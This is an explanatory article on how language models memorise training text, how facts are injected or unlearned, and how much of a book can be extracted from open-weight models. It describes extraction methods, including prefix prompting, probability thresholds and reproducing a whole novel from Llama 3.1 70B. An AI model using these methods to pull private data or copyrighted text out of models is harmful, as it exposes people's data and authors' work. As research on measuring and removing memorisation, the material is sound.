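# Memorised Text and Injected Knowledge in Language Models, and How Completely Either Can Be Removed

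## What do language models keep from their training text, and why add to it or remove it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers set its internal numbers, called weights, by training it on a very large body of text, and the finished weights hold traces of that text in several forms. The model can reproduce some passages almost word for word. It also retains many facts without any fixed wording, so it can state them in new sentences, and it has skills, such as arithmetic, that no single document taught. Developers often want to change what a model has retained after training, which is harder than editing a database. Adding new facts to a trained model is called knowledge injection. Changing a trained model so that designated content no longer influences it is called machine unlearning, or just unlearning.

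### How training leaves text in the weights

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, while words in other languages are split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's simplified example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

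During training the true next token is already there in the text, so a program can score each prediction without human help. The score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* averages it over a stretch of T tokens:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". A procedure called gradient descent then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Learning a general rule and storing a passage both lower the loss, so gradient descent can lead to either.

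Reciting a passage requires very low loss, because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 48 tokens had a probability of 0.44, random sampling would reproduce the passage about eight times in a billion billion attempts. At 0.99 per token, it would succeed about 62 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can recite a passage at lower token probabilities, but it departs from the text once a wrong token ranks highest.

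Developers call this first, longest stage pretraining. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (the weights and a smaller group of numbers called biases) and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is about 37 tokens per parameter, far too many for the model to store all the text verbatim. Much of the text comes from snapshots of the web, which include copyrighted books, phone numbers and email addresses that filters have missed.

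Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of a dozen to a hundred or so similar blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between words. In the 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired": to work out what "it" means, the layer has to draw on the vector (the list of numbers) that represents "chicken". In simplified form, the output at position i is a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones,

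aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, for all j ≤ i,

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and αᵢⱼ is its share. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix; in the original transformer this expanded 512 numbers to 2,048 and shrank them back. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for that position, from which the model finally reads off the next-token probabilities.

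Many researchers think of the MLP as a lookup table. In the account summarised by *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a pattern in the input matches a stored "key" and the layer adds the associated "value", with factual recall concentrated in the MLPs of the middle blocks. Attention carries the result to where the model needs it. The experiments in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) give this picture some support. The researchers calculated MLPs that store chosen facts, placed them inside transformers, and changed the facts by swapping one MLP for another. It is harder to locate where recited passages are stored. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) judge that memorisation is probably spread widely through the weights, though they could trace some directions related to recitation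 to particular layers.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller and more specific body of text. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into something that answers questions, is the familiar case. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so each new version is as large as the original. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, considered that prohibitively expensive and proposed leaving the original weights frozen. Their method trains only a small addition, an adapter. In the notation of *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on running many adapters at once, a weight matrix W with h rows and d columns becomes

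W′ = W + AB,

where A has h rows and only r columns, and B has r rows and d columns. The number r, the rank, is small. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows and a rank of 4, the adapter has 98,304 trainable numbers against about 151 million in W. One of the two thin matrices starts at zero, so that training begins from the unchanged model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that they had to save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

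Subtracting the product AB restores W, even if AB has a large effect. An adapter therefore suits content that may need to be removed later, provided the content was added only through the adapter. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, also describe the reverse use, in which developers train an adapter on unwanted text and then subtract its contribution from the base model. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, left the MLPs frozen, and tested on tasks such as summarising conversations and writing database queries, so their results provide little evidence about how well an adapter stores new facts.

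### A paragraph, a fact and a sum

Merullo and colleagues place language models' abilities on a spectrum from recitation to reasoning. Reciting a paragraph from a novel requires remembering its exact words. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France falls between recitation and reasoning, because the fact is specific but does not depend on any particular sentence. Arithmetic requires new answers, though the model may remember the rules for producing them.

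Of the things a model keeps from its training text, verbatim passages are the easiest to test for. Merullo and colleagues gave a model the first 64 tokens of a training passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 48. MUSE, a set of unlearning tests on books and news that Shi and colleagues published in 2024, instead measures the degree of verbatim recall. Its verbatim score, as *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) defines it, is the average overlap between the model's continuation and the true one. The overlap is measured with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. A low score is the goal after unlearning, but a model that has lost the wording may still answer questions about the plot. MUSE therefore has a separate knowledge score, which compares the model's answers with the correct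 ones. *GROM* (2026) uses both scores, and treats a low knowledge score as good on the material to be forgotten and a high one as good on everything else.

Completing the sentence "The capital of France is" with "Paris" proves very little about what a model knows, since that string must occur many times in the training text, so a tester has to vary the wording. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examined models that handle images as well as text, and compared a model trained on the target facts with one trained without them. Rotating the order of the multiple-choice answers shrank the gap between the two from 0.18–0.21 to 0.05–0.11, so much of what had looked like knowledge depended on the layout of the question. MLLMU-Bench, a widely used benchmark, failed the paper's check that the model had learned the target material at all, and an unlearning score is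 meaningless if it hadn't.

Narrow questions also give misleading results after removal. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), models that had undergone unlearning seemed to forget what they should and retain the rest when tested on one set of questions. A broader set showed that they had forgotten far too little and, in some cases, that unlearning had failed completely. The paper also uses questions in 16 tiers of decreasing closeness to the target to measure how far the damage to other knowledge spread. If someone removes the fact about Paris, the model should still give the correct location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of Italy.

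Jurafsky and Martin, who give 457 plus 3 as an example of addition, insist that developers test a model on questions they did not train it on. Adding two long random numbers is an easy way to do this, because the sum will almost certainly appear nowhere in the training text. If the ability to add were removed, accuracy on such sums would fall in every format, whether they were written in digits or as word problems. It is much less clear what a developer would delete to cause this, since removing one arithmetic textbook would make no noticeable difference.

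These abilities also depend partly on the same weights. When Merullo and colleagues edited weights to reduce recitation, the model got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text held up. Anyone who removes memorised text should therefore test the model's arithmetic as well.

### Why people add content, and why they take it out

Developers usually inject facts into a model because its weights stop changing when training ends, so it lacks information about later changes, such as a new government, new prices or new software commands. A user can instead supply a new fact in the prompt, but this doesn't change the weights, so the model no longer has the fact in the next conversation. A search engine or document store can supply the fact each time, but the model then depends on an outside system.

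The reasons for removal are more varied, and they call for removing different things. Copyright protects an author's expression rather than the facts in it, so a novelist's complaint concerns the wording. Privacy concerns a fact about a person, in whatever words the model states it. A method that stops a model from reproducing the novelist's text may therefore still leave it able to paraphrase someone's address. Safety often concerns a capability, such as working out how to make a toxic molecule. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the current interest in removal to about 2016 and the European "right to be forgotten". Lawyers still dispute that right's application to trained models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds outdated information to the reasons for removal, and Lizzo and Heck add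 bias, toxic answers and hidden backdoors.

### What successful removal would look like

Researchers first divide the training data into a forget set, which contains the examples to be removed, and a retain set, which contains the examples whose effect must stay. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, D is all the training data, D_f is the forget set, and D_r = D \ D_f is the retain set. A training procedure 𝒜 produces the original weights when applied to D and the retrained reference when applied to D_r alone. The retrained reference is the model that would have existed without the forget set.

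That reference matters because the right score after removal is seldom zero. A model that never saw the paragraph would still guess some of its words from ordinary English, so a score below that level means the removal did unnecessary damage. *Validity-Gated Evaluation* recommends comparing every result with both the retrained reference and the untouched original. TOFU, Maini and colleagues' 2024 benchmark of invented author biographies, uses a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model can be distinguished from a model trained only on the retain set, based on the forgotten examples. Passing doesn't prove that the models are the same, since the test may miss a real difference, and formal definitions of removal require more.

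Retraining a large model without the unwanted text, which the field calls the "gold standard" for removal, is often prohibitively expensive. It also requires someone to decide what belongs in the forget set, the text to be left out. For the novel, that might include reviews that quote the paragraph. For Paris, it might include a large share of all writing about France, and for addition, nobody could draw up the list. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman: a developer could remove every copyrighted image of him and still leave photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween.

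"Unlearning" can refer to three different operations, which differ in what happens to, for example, a phone number on a web page in the training data. Deleting a record means removing the page from the stored training data. The existing model does not change and will output the number as before. Suppressing an answer means stopping the model from outputting the number, with an output filter or further training, though the weights may still hold it. A filter has to contain information about what to block, so the number stays somewhere in the system. Removing an influence means that the weights no longer reflect the page at all, as in a model retrained without it.

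Deletion is enough to remove information that a model looks up in an external memory, but facts stored in the weights have no separate entry to delete. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that keeps much of its factual knowledge in such a memory. Erasing the relevant entries passed the TOFU test and preserved the model's general performance.

Removing the influence of a piece of information also doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce it. A model retrained without a particular phone number has still learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like, and could still produce the deleted one. Bogen and colleagues give a more troubling case, in which a model retrained without one person's data infers that person's health from similar people's records and details that a user types into the prompt. They interpret most methods that developers now call unlearning for generative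 models as aiming at suppression, with no guarantee that the influence has gone.

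## How does memorised text differ from knowledge that generalises?

A language model asked for 2 to the power 100 may output 1267650600228229401496703205376, whether it calculated the answer or retained the 31 digits from a web page. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use this example in *How much do language models memorize?* to argue that output alone cannot prove memorisation. A user can also get a model to output almost any string with a suitable prompt. For example, a model asked to repeat the word "cat" a thousand times produces a long, exact text that would not count as memorised.

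A model that continues a real web page word for word has not necessarily memorised that page. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that exactly completed passages researchers had filtered out of their training data. Some were easy to continue, such as the alphabet from K onwards or a run of dates in December. Another was a list of American presidents with their terms of office, which no pattern predicts but which many other pages contain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, by supplying 25 tokens of a training document and checking the next 25. The model recited many documents, with software licences and other boilerplate prominent among them. To decide whether a model has memorised a passage, a researcher needs to estimate what it would have output if it had not been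 trained on that passage.

### Training with and without the passage

The most direct estimate comes from training models both ways. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

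Accuracy here is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 of the 400 had therefore seen any given document and about 300 had not, so the same models could be used for every document. Training a separate pair of models for each document would have taken far too much compute, and random variation between training runs would have hidden the effect of a single document. The models they trained had about 112 million parameters each, which is small by current standards.

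In the news dataset, including an announcement typed entirely in capitals in the training set raised models' accuracy on it by 65 percentage points, giving it a score of 0.65. A report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Formulaic notices about stock options scored about 0.04, because models trained without one notice were still trained on others almost identical to it. Some very hard texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

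Among roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). In extraction tests, by contrast, models recite repeated text most readily. These results are compatible because a model may perfectly recite a famous paragraph that appears on thousands of pages, even though leaving out any one page would change almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues want their measure to exclude common knowledge of this kind, such as the fact that Paris is a city in France. For someone who wants the paragraph gone, however, a low score means that deleting one document and retraining would not help.

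The same 400 models also show how training on one document affects predictions about another. Training on one website's copy of a news agency story about Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on another site's copy by 12 percentage points. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 tended to have much less influence on other texts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these documents were low-quality text that a model can only learn by rote and that doesn't help it predict anything else.

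### Why an accurate model may have to memorise

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that developers often cannot prevent such memorisation without making the model less accurate. He studies classifiers, which are programs that assign a label such as "bird" to an example. The definition above extends his, which says that a learning algorithm has memorised an example's label if the resulting model is likely to get the label right when the example is in the training set and unlikely to otherwise.

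His argument starts from the fact that real categories contain a few common subgroups and a long tail of rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, vary by species, angle and background. In a dataset of n examples, some subgroups will appear exactly once. If such a subgroup makes up about 1/n of the population the data were drawn from, memorising its single example will help with future members. If it is far rarer, memorising the example gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, but long-tailed data contain enough subgroups of the useful kind that an algorithm does better by memorising all the single examples, including the useless ones.

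Feldman turns this into an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong).

The quantity τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once in the data. In one example, n = 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 possible items, and the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the samples then appear only once, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that fits none of these single samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum. The optimal error rate is about 15 per cent when there are ten equally common labels.

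Some evidence comes from differentially private training, which strictly limits the effect of any single example on the model. Feldman cites classifiers of photographed house numbers that reached 82.7 per cent accuracy with private training and 92.8 per cent without it. But private training also adds random noise, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, so it does not directly explain why language models can recite novels. Remembering that one odd photograph shows a bird takes far less information than remembering a paragraph. The theorem gives good reason to expect that a model must memorise rare facts to answer questions about them, but no reason to think it must memorise their wording. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also describes it as unclear how far such results extend to more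 typical datasets.

### Counting memorisation in bits

Nobody can train a current large model 400 times, and the companies that own such models seldom release the training data. Morris and colleagues therefore used compression to define memorisation for one finished model and one passage. If a model assigns a passage the probability p, arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store the passage in about −log₂ p bits for anyone who also has the model. Ten random digits normally take about 33 bits, but they take about 0.15 bits with a model that gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.9.

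Let X be the training data, Θ̂ the trained model, and H the number of bits needed on average to describe something. The total information that the model holds about its data is

total memorisation = H(X) − H(X | Θ̂),

where the bar means "for someone who already has". Some of this information is about language and the world in general. To separate it out, Morris and colleagues introduce Θ, the true process that generates data of this kind, and define

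unintended memorisation = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂).

This is the saving that the trained model offers to someone who already knows the general pattern. Generalisation is whatever remains of the total.

These formulas describe averages over many possible datasets, whereas a researcher usually has one dataset and one model. For that case Morris and colleagues replace H with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No algorithm can calculate this length exactly, so they estimate it from the probabilities that two models assign to the passage. The target is the model under study, and the reference stands in for the general pattern. Someone with both models would use whichever predicts the passage better, so the estimate for a passage x comes to

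unintended memorisation of x = log₂ max{p_target(x), p_ref(x)} − log₂ p_ref(x).

The result is zero unless the target gives the passage a higher probability than the reference does. Suppose a reference that is fairly good at arithmetic gives the correct value of 2 to the power 100 a probability of 0.5, and the target gives it 0.99. The target then has about one bit of unintended memorisation. For a random ten-digit phone number, the reference can do no better than chance, which is one in ten billion. If the target gives the number a probability of 0.9, it has memorised about 33 bits, even though the phone number is much shorter than the value of 2 to the power 100.

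A figure for unintended memorisation depends on the reference model as well as the target, so anyone who quotes it should name both. A reference that could not multiply and treated every digit as equally likely would make the same correct answer look like about 100 bits of memorisation. A reference that had memorised the phone number would hide the target's memorisation of it. This matters in practice because, for real text, Morris and colleagues used references trained on larger datasets that included the target's training data. They compared each target with a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset, and also with an "oracle", the model that compressed the evaluation text best, which could be much larger.

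### How much fits into a parameter

Random strings avoid the problem because their general pattern is known exactly and cannot help predict the next token, so whatever a model retains about them is unintended memorisation. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps on datasets of different sizes. Models with enough capacity memorised the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total bits retained levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

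The models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average across model shapes was 3.51 with 16-bit parameters (bf16) and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters (fp32), so doubling the size of each parameter increased capacity by only about 9 per cent. A model with 6.86 million 16-bit parameters memorised 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 of the strings. Training may not find the best weights, so these figures are lower bounds on what the architecture could hold.

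Morris and colleagues trained models on real, deduplicated web text, which contains patterns that models can generalise from. Unintended memorisation grew with model size and shrank as the training set grew. Performance on unseen text got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the information exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model with no room left to store passages separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing is generalisation. Models trained on the largest sets gave exact completions for unseen passages about as often as for passages they had trained on, so an exact completion no longer indicated memorisation.

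Morris and colleagues used the largest models in the study, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to check a formula for membership inference, not to estimate capacity. Membership inference means guessing from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training set. For 171 million training passages, the formula predicted a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and the measured score was 0.546.

Running out of capacity cannot be the only reason that models generalise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise every training answer, yet learned the general rule at once. Larger models memorised the answers first and generalised only later, a delay known as grokking. The change came at roughly the size where memorising an equally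 large set of random answers became faster than learning the rule, so the speed of learning matters as well as capacity. Song and Ye also measured a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter, so the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter does not apply to every set-up.

The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is still useful for a rough calculation. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At that rate, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 0.002 bits per token of training text. This extrapolates from models hundreds of times smaller, trained on random strings, and assumes that unintended memorisation takes up the entire capacity.

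The average is also a poor guide to any particular passage, because memorisation is very uneven. Suppose a good reference model needs three bits per token to encode ordinary prose. Memorising a 50-token passage completely would then take 150 bits, and 28.8 billion bits would be enough for 192 million such passages, or less than 0.1 per cent of the training text. A model can therefore have memorised almost none of its training text and still reproduce many copyrighted paragraphs.

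### Why the figure for facts is lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, arrived at about 2 bits per parameter using a different measure, which counted only the bits a model had learned about names and attributes. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, and wrote biographies from varying sentence templates. Apart from the name, each person carries about 47.6 bits of information. Predicting a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" added nothing to the count, however well the model did it.

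Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different words, to store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. Compressing the finished model so that each parameter took up 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Removing all the MLP layers made little difference to capacity at 1,000 exposures, which complicates the common view that facts are stored in those layers. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 exposures, but only twofold if a special token was placed in front of the useful text.

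Morris and colleagues counted every token of a fixed string and found 3.6 bits per parameter, while Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found 2 bits by counting facts that a model could also use to answer new questions. The two studies counted different things, so 3.6 is probably not a refinement of the earlier figure, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats it as one and combines the two into a range of 2 to 4 bits. The experiments also differed in data and training, so the gap of 1.6 bits does not measure how much capacity it takes to store wording.

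The two figures also do not correspond to unintended memorisation and generalisation. An invented person's birth date does not follow from any general pattern, so it counts as unintended memorisation under Morris and colleagues' definition, even if the model can produce it in new sentences. A private address can likewise be both knowledge that generalises across wordings and information about one particular document.

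Adapters, the small trainable additions to frozen weights, have a similar capacity per trainable parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied the random-string approach of Morris and colleagues to a model of 2.2 million parameters and found a capacity of 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At that rate, a rank-4 adapter for one of GPT-3's large square matrices, which has 98,304 trainable parameters, could hold roughly 25 to 42 kilobytes.

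Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that models store a fixed number of bits per parameter. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, allowing up to 40,000 exposures to each fact. As the sets grew from 45 facts to 49,920, the necessary width (the length of the model's internal vectors) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that earlier researchers saw a proportional relationship because they trained too briefly or tuned too little, and that the figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter hold only for particular dataset sizes. But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which stores a vector for every name and grew along with the data. A 16-bit number cannot hold more than 16 bits, so capacity cannot grow exponentially with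 the number of parameters once all the weights are included. The result still suggests that longer training and better tuning would raise the earlier estimates.

### Recall assembled from near-duplicates

All these measurements treat a passage as a unit that is either in the training data or not. Real training data contain many versions of the same text, and Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) show in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a model can piece a passage together from them. They wrote artificial 100-token passages and continued training four models, of roughly one to three billion parameters, on data containing a passage and altered copies of it. They then measured how easily membership inference could detect the original passage, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

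An altered copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. Insertions had less effect. A copy with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens was worth 0.83 in GPT-Neo, one of the four models. Reordering had more effect, and reversing the relative order of a tenth of the token pairs reduced a copy's worth to about 0.53.

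Meaning had surprisingly little effect on memorisation. In GPT-Neo, a copy with 10 replacements had 0.65 of the effect of an exact copy if the new words fitted the context and 0.54 if they were random. Paraphrases by other language models had only 0.13 to 0.34 of the effect, and those that kept the most wording had the most. A copy with 15 random tokens strengthened the memory more than any of the paraphrases, even though the random tokens often made the sentence nonsensical. This fits the distinction between memorised text and knowledge quite well, since rewording helps a model learn a fact but does little to help it memorise a passage. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might depend more on meaning.

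Near-duplicates are common even in cleaned data. The makers of SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens, had already removed near-identical documents from it. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times in the dataset and searched a 5 per cent sample for variants. Scaled up to the full dataset, their counts imply about 4,000 close variants per sequence, and more than 20,000 if looser matches count. Some came from a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow the same template. Developers often delete any repeated run of 50 tokens, but this would leave thousands of the variants in place. A forget set that lists only exact copies of a passage would also miss them, so a model retrained without those copies might still recite the passage.

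### Recall that depends on reasoning

These difficulties matter more because memorised text and general skills can overlap closely in a model, so a developer may be unable to cut out one and leave the other. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found such overlap in *Reason to Rote*. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. The model could reproduce those wrong answers only by memorising them. For example, it might have to learn that 3012 + 2473 is 7143, when the correct sum is 5485.

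The model learned to add first. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sum for nearly all the corrupted examples, although it had never seen those sums in training. It began to output the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and by the end it had memorised almost all of them while still adding correctly elsewhere. It also still calculated the correct sums for the corrupted examples. When Du and colleagues decoded the model's internal state at the third of its four layers, they found the first digit of the correct sum in about half of these examples and the first digit of the memorised answer in about a tenth. By the final layer, the memorised answer had almost completely replaced the correct one.

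Another task showed that recalling memorised answers could depend on the reasoning steps. The model had to answer questions such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on, which requires identifying the mentor as Drew and then Drew's crush as Helen. Drew is irrelevant to a memorised wrong answer, but when Du and colleagues erased the information about the mentor from the model's internal state, the model also became worse at recalling memorised answers. The effect was milder than on questions it answered by reasoning.

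In the addition model, memorisation consisted largely of small exceptions to existing behaviour. One neuron normally responded to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. Its value for 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, which helped the model to output the memorised wrong answer, 6108, instead of 7564. Restoring the earlier MLP activations sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers and left addition intact. This result is encouraging for removal, but the method required a copy of the model saved before it memorised anything, which a developer may not have for web text present from the start of training.

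The overlap may help explain why arithmetic got worse when Merullo and colleagues edited weights to reduce recitation. The evidence is indirect, because Du and colleagues studied wrong answers in small models trained from scratch, and memorising a wrong sum is different from memorising a paragraph of a novel. Abilities also vary in how much they depend on memory. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, reports that memorisation affects factual question answering most, and that this effect grows with model size, while translation and reasoning lead to more novel output.

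## How much training text can be recovered from released models, and is it a copy in law?

Researchers measure how much text a model has memorised mainly by extraction, which means getting the model to output passages from its training data. This is easiest with open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, because anyone can download the weights and see the probability the model gives each token. Users of a commercial chatbot see only its answers, and filters may block some of those. Studies of both kinds of system have found that models can reproduce some novels almost in full, but almost nothing of many more books. Judges and legal scholars disagree about whether a model that can reproduce a novel is itself a copy of it.

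### From yes or no to a probability

The usual test is called discoverable extraction. A researcher takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first part (the prefix), and checks whether greedy decoding produces the rest (the suffix) exactly. Merullo and colleagues' recitation test worked this way. The prefix and suffix are most often 50 tokens each.

This test gives a yes or a no, whereas most chatbots choose tokens partly at random and may recite a passage on one attempt but not on the next. Probabilistic extraction measures how often they would succeed. For a passage z with a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of j tokens, the probability of producing the exact suffix is

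p(z) = Π Pr(token t | all tokens before it), for t from a + 1 to a + j.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token suffix in which every token has a probability of 90 per cent. The model would recite the passage in about 0.5 per cent of attempts, since 0.9^50 is about 0.005. With 100 such tokens, the figure drops to 0.0027 per cent.

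The two tests can disagree in either direction. Greedy decoding would reproduce that 50-token suffix every time, because a token with a probability of 90 per cent always ranks first. If instead 49 of the tokens had a probability of 99 per cent and the remaining one had 45 per cent, while another candidate for its position had 50 per cent, greedy decoding would choose the other candidate and fail the test. Random sampling would still produce the exact suffix in more than a quarter of attempts.

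Cooper and colleagues calculated p(z), the probability that a model reproduces a passage's suffix exactly from its prefix, without running the model thousands of times. They gave each model the whole true passage once and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to the suffix tokens. They counted a passage as extracted if p(z) was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in 1,000 attempts, which requires a typical probability of about 87 per cent per token. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, p(z) was 35.2 per cent with the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, so a user would need about three attempts on average to extract it.

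### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues applied this test to the full text of 200 books, using 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated by torrent and that several developers used as training data. The researchers tested the first 100 tokens of each book, then moved 10 characters forward and tested again, continuing through the book. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 overlapping windows. They used so much overlap because outsiders seldom know how a developer divided the text for training, and a passage that is hard to extract from one starting point may be easy to extract from another a few words later.

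They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Its coverage was below 2 per cent for most books, but about 96 per cent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

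The table gives Cooper and colleagues' coverage figures for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta over its use of his books. The columns show how much coverage remains when the minimum probability for extraction rises from 1 to 50 per cent.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
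| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Even when coverage is high, a user relying on this method would already need at least half of the novel, because each suffix follows 50 tokens of the true text. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run. They supplied the first few words of the first chapter, and the model then continued from its own output. They used a decoding method without randomness, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable. The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.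 Most differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a single-line paragraph. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most other books they tested.

The models might have produced some of this text by chance or by guessing well, since the previous section described models that completed passages missing from their training data. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training Llama 3.1. In one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every suffix had a probability below 10⁻¹³ per cent, less than a trillionth of the threshold, except for copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. They could extract only four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in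 Power* from it, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably memorised these from other sources. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a model has memorised a passage, but not that it memorised the passage from a particular copy of a particular book.

### Why the average is so low

Researchers extract very few passages when they sample at random from all of Books3, about 0.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Defendants in copyright cases have used low rates like this to describe memorisation as a rare bug. But one book makes up only about 0.0005 per cent of Books3, so a model could reproduce all of *1984* without visibly changing the average.

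Across nearly 200,000 books of similar length, an average of 0.6 per cent would equal the text of about 1,200 complete books, although much of it consists of scattered passages. This average describes the training data as a whole, so it is almost useless to a novelist suing over one novel.

The sample of 200 books cannot show how many other novels a model has memorised, because Cooper and colleagues drew only half of it at random. They chose the rest to include works linked to the plaintiffs in the case against Meta, some obscure titles, and popular books they suspected models had memorised.

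### Repetition, size and the length of the prompt

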